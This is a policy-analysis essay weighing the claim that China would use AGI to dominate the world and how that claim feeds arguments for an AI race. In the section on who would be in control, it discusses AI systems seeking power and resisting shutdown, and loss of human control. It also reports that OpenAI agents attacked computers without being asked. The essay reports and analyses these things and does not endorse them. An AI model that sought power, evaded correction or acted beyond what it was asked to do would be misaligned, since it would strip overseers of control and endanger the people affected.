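# Would a Chinese AGI Seek World Control? The Claim, the Evidence and Its Use in Arguments for an AI Race

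## What the claim says and what it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Many American politicians, officials and AI executives say that if China builds it first, China will use it to dominate the world. They use this claim to argue for building AI faster, keeping advanced chips away from Chinese laboratories, and sometimes rejecting any agreement that would slow the work. Nobody can test the claim directly, because it is a forecast of what the Chinese government would do with technology it does not yet have. But it depends on several smaller claims, and there is evidence about some of those.

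Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave one of the starkest versions of the claim at an event in Washington on 8 September 2026: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he also indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, an essay sceptical of such talk, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying that a Chinese victory would make AI "a tool for global surveillance and control". Quaggin's *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI in June 2026 to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers. Mast said it could make a superhero or a supervillain, and he cast China as the villain.

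These are all political statements with domestic purposes. Bessent seems to have been answering Americans who object to data centres in their neighbourhoods, and Mast was speaking at an event on chip policy. Of the three, only Cruz says what China would do. Some Chinese commentators make the same charge against the United States. Victor Gao, of the Centre for China and Globalisation in Beijing, accuses Washington of militarising AI and says that China will never let any country achieve "AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

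### The vocabulary

People define AGI differently, and a loose definition brings it years closer than a strict one. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Since September 2026 that word has had a second, confusing use. President Trump dislikes "artificial" because to him it means fake, and after he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that month, the White House said the two had agreed to call the technology as a whole "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* explains. That use covers even a program that sorts email, while AI researchers use the word for something that may not exist for years.

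The idea that a technological lead could bring world control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang on two ways a state might get one. A superintelligence might find cyber weapons that cripple an enemy's command and control. Or it might improve itself, use each improved version to make a better one, and so give its owner a scientific lead that nobody could close. The second process is usually called an intelligence explosion, and in the fastest scenarios it takes weeks or even hours. A country can have the best army in the world, or most of the world's export markets, and still fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defined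 it.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails badly enough, it may lead to loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop the system. Compute means the chips and computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Export controls are government restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to other countries, which the United States uses to limit China's compute. "Party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party together with the government and army it directs.

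### Chronology

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- September 2017: Vladimir Putin tells Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, which urges the United States to reach superintelligence before China.
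- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that rivals American ones.
- May 2026: Trump visits China, his first meeting with Xi in a year for which VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) lists four, the last still planned.
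- September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree on a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
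- December 2026: Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Florida.

### Who would be in control?

"A Chinese AGI would seek to control the world" can mean two things. Usually the speaker means that the Party-state would use an obedient AGI to dominate the world. Taken literally, it means that the AGI itself would seek power because of how its developers built it, in which case Beijing would lose power along with everyone else.

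American politicians nearly always have in mind an AI that follows orders. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Cruz said in September 2026 that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather have American ones than Chinese ones. That preference makes sense only if the robots still obey someone. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, worries about AI that no one controls. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* reports that he wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI that neither country wins if humans lose control.

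An AI system might seek power because having more resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any long-term aim. Developers train modern systems instead of writing goals into them directly, and training can leave a system with aims they did not intend. CBS News describes the fear that a superintelligence would come to treat humans as rivals for essential resources. This reasoning applies as much to a system from California as to one from China. In a specifically Chinese version, engineers might train a system to put the Party's survival above everything else, and it might pursue that aim far more literally than any official wanted. Cruz suggests something similar when he says that the winning nation's values will be "reflected in AI", but he goes on to describe a tool in communist hands, so he probably still has an obedient system in mind.

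The remedies for the two dangers conflict, so it matters which one a speaker has in mind. An American lead offers some protection against an obedient Chinese AGI. It helps against a power-seeking one only if American developers know how to build their own AGI safely, and rushing makes that harder.

### What would count as world control?

Panickssery complains that people mix up three threats when they talk about China winning. The first is conquest, in which China overthrows or captures other governments, including the American one. The second is victory in a cold war, in which China becomes so rich and admired that much of the world copies its way of governing. The third is that the Party-state makes itself safe from being overthrown, whereas if America won the race, it could topple the Party-state and install a government it preferred.

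A single phrase can combine a worry about control at home with a worry about control abroad. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned of authoritarian movements that would use AI to "cement and expand their power", which covers both securing a regime at home and seeking control of other countries. The investor Marc Andreessen's worry about a darker Chinese vision displacing the American way of life could be about conquest or influence. Panickssery reads a passage by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a worry about a regime that nobody could remove.

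These outcomes require very different leads over other countries. China would need something like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage to conquer countries that have nuclear weapons. Winning a cold war would take a long lead in wealth and technology, and there would be no single moment of victory. Securing the regime at home might take no lead, since a government that gets AGI two years late can still use it to watch its own citizens. An American victory in the race would therefore do little to prevent that last outcome unless Washington meant to use its lead to bring down the Chinese government. Few advocates of racing say they want this.

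### The argument in six steps

With an obedient AGI and the strong sense of world control, the full argument runs as follows.

1. The Chinese state is trying to build AGI. It is not enough that some Chinese companies want to. The state has to want it too, and put money, chips and people behind it. As late as September 2026 Khanna was still asking the three companies for their plans, and asking American intelligence agencies how well Xi and the Party understand the risks.

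2. China could get there first. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States leads by at least a year, maybe a year and a half. Wang also puts China behind, though not by years. The number that matters for the argument is the chance that China would arrive first *if America slowed down*, which is higher than its chance on the present course. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had that situation in mind when he said that rushed AI regulation would lose the race.

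3. Being first gives a decisive strategic advantage. The lead has to be large enough, and last long enough, for its holder to act before anyone catches up. If the runner-up has a similar system six months later, the six months have to suffice.

4. The Chinese state would keep control of the system. Its developers would have to solve alignment, or at least get close enough that the system carries out orders at the moment when it is most powerful.

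5. The state would use the advantage to dominate. Panickssery thinks that China's record gives no reason to expect this. A reader replied under his essay that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence, able to take over the world easily and at almost no cost, would obviously do so. The two may disagree less than it seems, because the reader has assumed an extreme form of step 3. The cheaper and safer domination becomes, the less a government's past restraint reveals about what it would do.

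6. That would be worse than the alternatives, so others must race. Bessent's version is short: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Alvin Wang Graylin, a critic of the whole argument, gives much the same summary in Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*: if America slows down China will not, authoritarian AI must not win, and therefore everyone has to run as fast as possible. He calls it "complete BS".

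The first five steps are factual claims that together make up the world-control claim. Step 6, the race argument, combines a value judgement with practical reasoning. Someone can accept the first five steps and still reject the sixth. Khanna accuses the Chinese companies of involvement in human rights abuses and of supporting China's military, and he concludes from their refusal to slow down that the two governments need a binding treaty. Someone else might doubt all five factual steps and still want America to move fast for the sake of economic growth.

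### How likely is the whole chain?

For the world-control claim to come true in this form, all five factual steps have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that each is 70% likely, given that the ones before it hold. The whole then comes to

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Somebody who finds every single step likely should still think that the conclusion is probably false. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs: at 90% a step it is 59%, and at 50% a step it is 3%. The 70% is only an illustration. The point is that confidence in a long argument has to be much higher at each link than most people would guess.

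A well-known way to misuse this kind of calculation is to split a claim into more and more steps until it looks absurd. Estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold helps prevent this. If China has already built AGI first, it has excellent engineers and a great deal of compute, so its chance of a decisive lead is higher than its position today would suggest. The 17% is also the probability of only one route to dominance. China might instead come to dominate slowly, through factories and trade, without a decisive moment.

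The same numbers imply about a 10% chance that Beijing reaches a decisive lead and then loses control of the system. The first three steps have a 34% chance of all holding, and if the state then has a 70% chance of keeping control, it has a 30% chance of losing it. On these inputs, loss of control is more than half as likely as deliberate domination, though politicians mention it far less.

None of this is enough to dismiss the claim, because a small probability can matter a great deal when the harm is very large. If there were a 2% chance that one government would permanently end self-rule everywhere else, reducing it to 1% would be worth enormous effort. People who make the world-control claim don't need it to be probable, but they do need the risk to be more than negligible, and they need racing to reduce it by more than it raises the probability of equally bad outcomes. Suppose an all-out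 American effort would cut the 17% to 7%, but the hurry would raise the chance of an American system escaping human control by fifteen percentage points. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the race would leave the world worse off, even if the claim about Beijing's intentions were true.

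## The case that Beijing would use AGI to dominate

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed version of the world-control claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He published it in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence could conquer other countries, including those with nuclear weapons. Others who make the claim expect milder outcomes and give different reasons.

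### Conquest

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each far smarter than the best human ones, and set many of them to work on weapons. He expects a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the advantage this would give with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers. But the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead, and the ground war took 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

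Amodei makes a similar comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he writes that a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He imagines 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on.

Neither Iraq nor the swordsmen had nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could destroy a nuclear deterrent before its owner used it. Better sensors might find the submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding, tiny drones might sabotage the weapons, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI improved itself very fast, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could perhaps shut down an enemy's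 forces by hacking alone. This is conjecture about machines nobody has built, and he concedes that unknown frictions could slow it down. The attack would also have to work almost perfectly the first time, since a few surviving missiles can destroy several cities.

This argument depends on China being a serious competitor, and in 2024 it looked well behind. Aschenbrenner expected the Party to notice AGI sooner or later. He argued that China could then build power stations and data centres faster than America, and steal either the key algorithms or a finished model from American laboratories with poor security. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks how the 2024 forecasts turned out and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and the claim about what the Party would do with an AGI is also a political forecast.

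### A dictatorship that lasts

Besides conquest, Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order or join a coup. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots that always obey, watch every citizen, and find the disloyal with near-perfect lie detectors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the same point about human enforcers. Its example is Xinjiang, where the security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

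A regime could do all this at home and still leave other countries alone. Aschenbrenner admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP and their authoritarian allies," and allows that Beijing might behave responsibly abroad. He then cites its record, including the camps that held a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and the threat to take Taiwan by force. Nearly everything on that list concerns people whom Beijing regards as its own subjects, so it is good evidence that the Party would use AGI for repression but weaker evidence that it would try to conquer the world. He adds that the Party openly seeks a "China-centric world order", but that could mean much less than ruling other countries.

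He is almost as worried about a close race as about losing one. America could slow down for safety if it led by two years, but if it led by only two months, he expects both countries to rush, and each would have a reason to destroy the other's data centres before falling behind for good. He also doubts that a treaty could hold in a close race, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a permanent advantage within months. So he wants America to get so far ahead that Beijing knows it cannot win, and then to offer a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the new weapons in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

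That guarantee is hard to reconcile with the second half of his argument, because it would leave the Party free to use AI to make its rule in China permanent.

### Spreading a model of control

The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed most fears about AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) but made an exception for China. He wrote that AI's greatest risk was that China would win "global AI dominance". He expected Beijing to spread its AI wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road programme or offers apps like TikTok. Fortune (2023) reported a month later that he thought the Chinese Communist Party would give other rulers the means to run a "perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state".

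Unlike Aschenbrenner, Andreessen claims to know what Beijing intends, since he says the Party discusses its plans in public. But he describes something closer to winning a cold war than to conquest. His example in a second interview, also covered by Fortune (2023), was security cameras with built-in AI, which Chinese companies are among the best in the world at making. A president who buys those cameras gains more control over his own citizens, but Beijing gains control over him only if he cannot change supplier or if someone in China can switch the system off. Such exports could therefore make the world less free without giving anyone control of it.

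Sam Altman framed the contest in 2024 as one between democratic and authoritarian AI. His warning is about a type of government, so someone can agree with it without believing that China seeks world control.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories release in 2028. The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies find few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead deters aggression and gives Washington something to bargain with.

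In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its factories, government and army. Chinese military hackers have got further into important infrastructure in America and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap models across much of the Global South, which gives the Party influence over those markets.

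In Anthropic's bad scenario, no country conquers another, and Chinese companies remain slightly behind American ones, although the introduction mentions them overtaking America. Anthropic expects the contest to continue without a finish line. The danger it describes is some mixture of harsher repression, a worse military balance and the loss of a cold war, and it follows from the kind of government China has. This is easier to believe than conquest because it does not require a decisive strategic advantage. But it is also a weaker reason to take extreme risks now, because democracies could go on resisting after 2028.

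### What Amodei says about a Chinese lead

Dario Amodei's emphasis has changed over two years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wanted a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI and keep it. In The Wall Street Journal the following January, Amodei (2025) wrote of a "historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Both pieces were mainly about what democracies could do with a lead.

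By January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei was paying more attention to what an autocracy could do with powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He singled out China because it is second to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay by a critic, says the futures he has described include a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that watches everything anyone does. That would be world control in the full sense, but he names China because of its abilities and form of government, and does not say that Beijing has a plan to achieve it.

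In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies in September to slow down, but only as far as the lead over China allowed. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and gave two reasons, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in full in *The Race to What?*. He argued that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

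The first reason is odd in this essay, because a few pages earlier Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents attacking computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and he admits to milder incidents at his own company. The second reason is about conquest, but he describes only power and leaves Beijing's intentions open, since a country can be in a position to dominate others without wanting to. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote more bluntly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He gives this as one of his reasons for opposing a halt to AI development.

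### Who gains from the argument

Most of these people stand to make money if Washington believes them. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports, and a course page at Aalborg University puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and he told his interviewer that once somebody mentions China in Washington, the talk turns to how American AI companies need to succeed. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

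Anthropic also has a large commercial stake in this debate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was ahead of OpenAI, when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic would also benefit from limits on Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

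None of this makes the argument wrong. Amodei also wants Washington to have the power to block unsafe models, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. Interests matter most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as the size of the American lead. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts the lead at six to nine months, or about 18 months if Chinese companies could not copy from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months with copying and 13 to 14 months without it. Chhabra's figures are only a little higher, and the difference is larger for the one that supports Anthropic's case for a crackdown on copying.

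### The argument from unchecked power

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei claims that Beijing has a plan for world conquest, which makes their case stronger. If an AGI obeyed the Chinese leadership and gave it a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign army could stop the leadership. Chinese courts, newspapers and voters already cannot. Generals and police officers perhaps could, but the leadership would no longer need them. Every other country's freedom would then depend on the self-restraint of a few people in Beijing, and later of their successors. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be hard for anyone "to resist the terrible temptation to use this power".

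The mention of successors matters, because the risk adds up over time. Suppose each leader has only a 10% chance of using the advantage to dominate other countries. The chance that at least one of five leaders in a row does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. The 10% is an arbitrary figure, and the calculation assumes that the advantage lasts through all five and that each leader decides independently. But it shows why even a sincere promise from the present leader would be poor protection, since it would not bind whoever came next.

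This argument is about power more than China, so it also applies to an American president. Amodei accepts much of this. He worries that an army of drones would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and he writes that AI soon "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Axios quotes him describing AI companies, presumably including his own, as "the next tier of risk". His remedies include giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons and banning the use of such weapons inside the United States.

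The argument from unchecked power therefore supports a race only if American institutions would restrain the holder of an AGI better than Chinese ones would. American institutions plainly do restrain leaders better today. The United States has competitive elections and independent courts, and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders and stay out of prison. It is less certain what would happen once a president no longer needed those officials. American institutions would probably still be the stronger restraint, but how much stronger depends partly on safeguards like Amodei's, which Congress would have to pass in time.

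### Has anyone shown that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, replied to Amodei the day after the September essay appeared. He accepts that the United States cannot stop while China carries on, and that it needs weapons and cyber defences to match China's. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He says debaters would see "an incomplete link chain" in the argument that China could dominate democracies because it is authoritarian and might lead in AI.

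Bauschard mainly asks what the lead would be in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, which a better model does not provide by itself. A lead might also disappear the next month, when a competitor releases something new. Bauschard thinks the lead that matters is a specific gap in ability that lets one side do something the other cannot counter.

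Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes mentions the alignment risks first and discusses military domination only on the assumption that Chinese developers avoid those risks.

The best reply to Bauschard is that nobody can verify a government's intentions, and that they can change faster than another country can build a defence. A prudent state therefore prepares for what a rival could do. On this view, there is no point asking for proof that Beijing plans to dominate the world, because it would come too late to act on. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly when he admits that he does not know what the Party wants and insists that America must win anyway.

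This deals with the demand for a plan, but most of Bauschard's questions are about capabilities. A state planning for a rival's capabilities still needs some idea of what they would be, and for cyberattacks there is a fairly good one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. Bauschard agrees that an attack America could not detect or counter would be serious, but it would still fall far short of military domination. The coalition won the Gulf War with equipment that its factories had spent years producing, and Aschenbrenner's argument for domination depends on robot factories.

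States also do not plan for capabilities alone. British submarines could destroy American cities, but the US government does not worry about this because it trusts the British government. Anyone who treats Chinese capabilities as a threat but not British ones has made a judgement about intentions or political systems. That judgement may well be right, but it needs evidence, which the appeal to prudence was supposed to make unnecessary.

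Beijing can also prepare for the worst. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September essay "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), and Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political system. Chen has some grounds for worry, since by The Decoder's account Amodei has advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese planner who prepares for the worst would have to take a 24-month American lead very seriously. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or sabotage American AI projects, if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

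This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Washington still has a good reason to keep up with China, which Bauschard never disputed. The case for building a lead too large for China to close is weaker, because the attempt could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

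## The case that the threat is inflated

Bauschard doubts that anyone has shown how a Chinese lead would result in domination. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, disputes the more basic claim that China is in the race Americans describe. His essay on this, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", circulated in 2025 and became a chapter of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, edited by Rangeley and Fairfax, in 2026.

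### What Ó hÉigeartaigh means by fiction

A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. By that test, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes, the story of America and China racing to dominate the world with AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh does see a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

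This claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that China is developing AI and competing in it, but says that the Chinese see the competition differently. The summary of his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* describes a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. He denies that China is locked in a race to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance, but he doesn't dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly calls the competition real and its risks genuine, but questions the idea of a finish line that gives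 the first to cross it a permanent advantage.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "race" means. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race rhetoric in 2018, in a paper with Stephen Cave. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cited that paper and agreed that such talk discourages precautions and cooperation, but said that an AI race had "long since established itself" in practice. Both can be right if one means a contest for AGI and the other ordinary competition over technology.

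### What American companies have said about China

"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have invoked China in American politics to argue for chip controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the study, follows the argument from 2017, the year of China's national AI plan, through newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns. Citing a New Yorker report, she writes that Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

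In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used Chinese competition as an argument on issues unrelated to AGI. He was testifying to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules. A photographer caught his private notes, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the reply he had prepared in case a senator suggested splitting up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

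In January 2025, Scale AI bought a newspaper advertisement with a code linking to a letter that set out a five-point plan for beating China. The company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI had a direct interest in military spending, since it had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

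Later in 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House science office, which was collecting advice for Trump's AI plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the letter and found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The copyright argument has some merit, because Chinese developers might train on books that American developers would have to pay for, but that advantage falls far short of world control.

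Companies have also used the fear of losing to China to oppose particular laws. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same fear in both American parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz said that America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

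People can also argue against regulation by citing China as a country that regulates too much. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of a company called DeepMedia, cautioning senators against copying the rules that China had already put in place. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had said that American rules would help China get ahead. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a country can regulate some things heavily and others lightly. But if Beijing does impose heavy rules on its own AI companies, it is harder to argue that any American rule would make the United States lose the race.

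These cases show that China is a useful argument for almost anything a technology company wants. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The cases don't show that companies invented the fear. A collection of statements about China will naturally include many companies making the argument, and it can't show how many laws would have failed without that argument.

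Some of the people who did the most to spread the AGI version had nothing to sell. Liu traces the American chip controls of October 2022 partly to researchers and officials who took AGI seriously. Several of them had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The officials seem to have believed what they said. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior staff spoke more bluntly about beating China in private than in public, and one would expect the opposite if the threat were only a public excuse.

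Playing down the threat can also be profitable. Nvidia, which makes the most sought-after AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and would earn more if Washington worried less about selling to China. The critics also have backers. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so the same foundation has paid for work on both sides of this dispute.

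### How interested groups inflate a threat

Political scientists use the term threat inflation for claims about a foreign danger that go well beyond the evidence. Jack Snyder's 1991 book *Myths of Empire* gives a classic explanation. An aggressive foreign policy usually brings large gains to a few groups, such as a branch of the military or an arms industry, while everyone else pays slightly more tax or faces slightly more risk, so only the few have a strong reason to organise. These groups also often know the most about the foreign threat, which makes it hard for outsiders to correct them. Several such groups can support each other's demands, and politicians who repeat a story for long enough may come to believe it.

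Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder and think the technology industry's lobbying resembles these past cases, though they allow that some of the people involved probably believe what they say. Most of the mechanism fits, since a company gets the contract or the looser rule while the whole public shares any extra danger from hurrying.

The part about privileged information fits less well. American laboratories know more than outsiders about the size of their lead, but they have no special access to Xi Jinping. If Zuckerberg or Altman says what the Chinese leadership plans to do, he has a stake in the answer and probably knows no more than any careful reader of Chinese politics.

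### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

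By August 1960 the American agencies could not agree on one figure. Their forecasts for the middle of 1961 were roughly these:

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force | 200 |
| CIA | 150 |
| US Army and Navy | 50 |
| Actual number ready to fire | about 4 |

Snyder's theory would predict this order. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for funding them. The Army and Navy were competing for the same budget, so they had a reason to keep the number down. Once American satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, an estimate of September 1961 cut the figure to between 10 and 25. That was still too high, and the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

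But self-interest explains only some of the error. The Air Force's estimate was four times that of the Army and Navy, but theirs was still about twelve times too high. Even if Kennedy had ignored everyone who stood to gain from a large number, he would still have expected dozens of missiles that did not exist. The rest of the error arose because nobody in Washington could see most of the Soviet Union, and because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

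The missile gap is an awkward precedent for Ó hÉigeartaigh because Khrushchev's boasts helped create the belief in it. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the strong version of the AI race story, by contrast, comes almost entirely from the American side. If he is right about China, Americans have less excuse for exaggerating today than they had in 1960.

### The German bomb

The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb was also mistaken, but greed had little to do with it. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to a new kind of bomb. The letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Szilard had good reason to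 fear a German bomb, and he was not looking for a government contract.

The Germans decided in 1942 that they could not build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war, and kept their project small. They never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which the Americans did in December 1942. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission learned from a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The American project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

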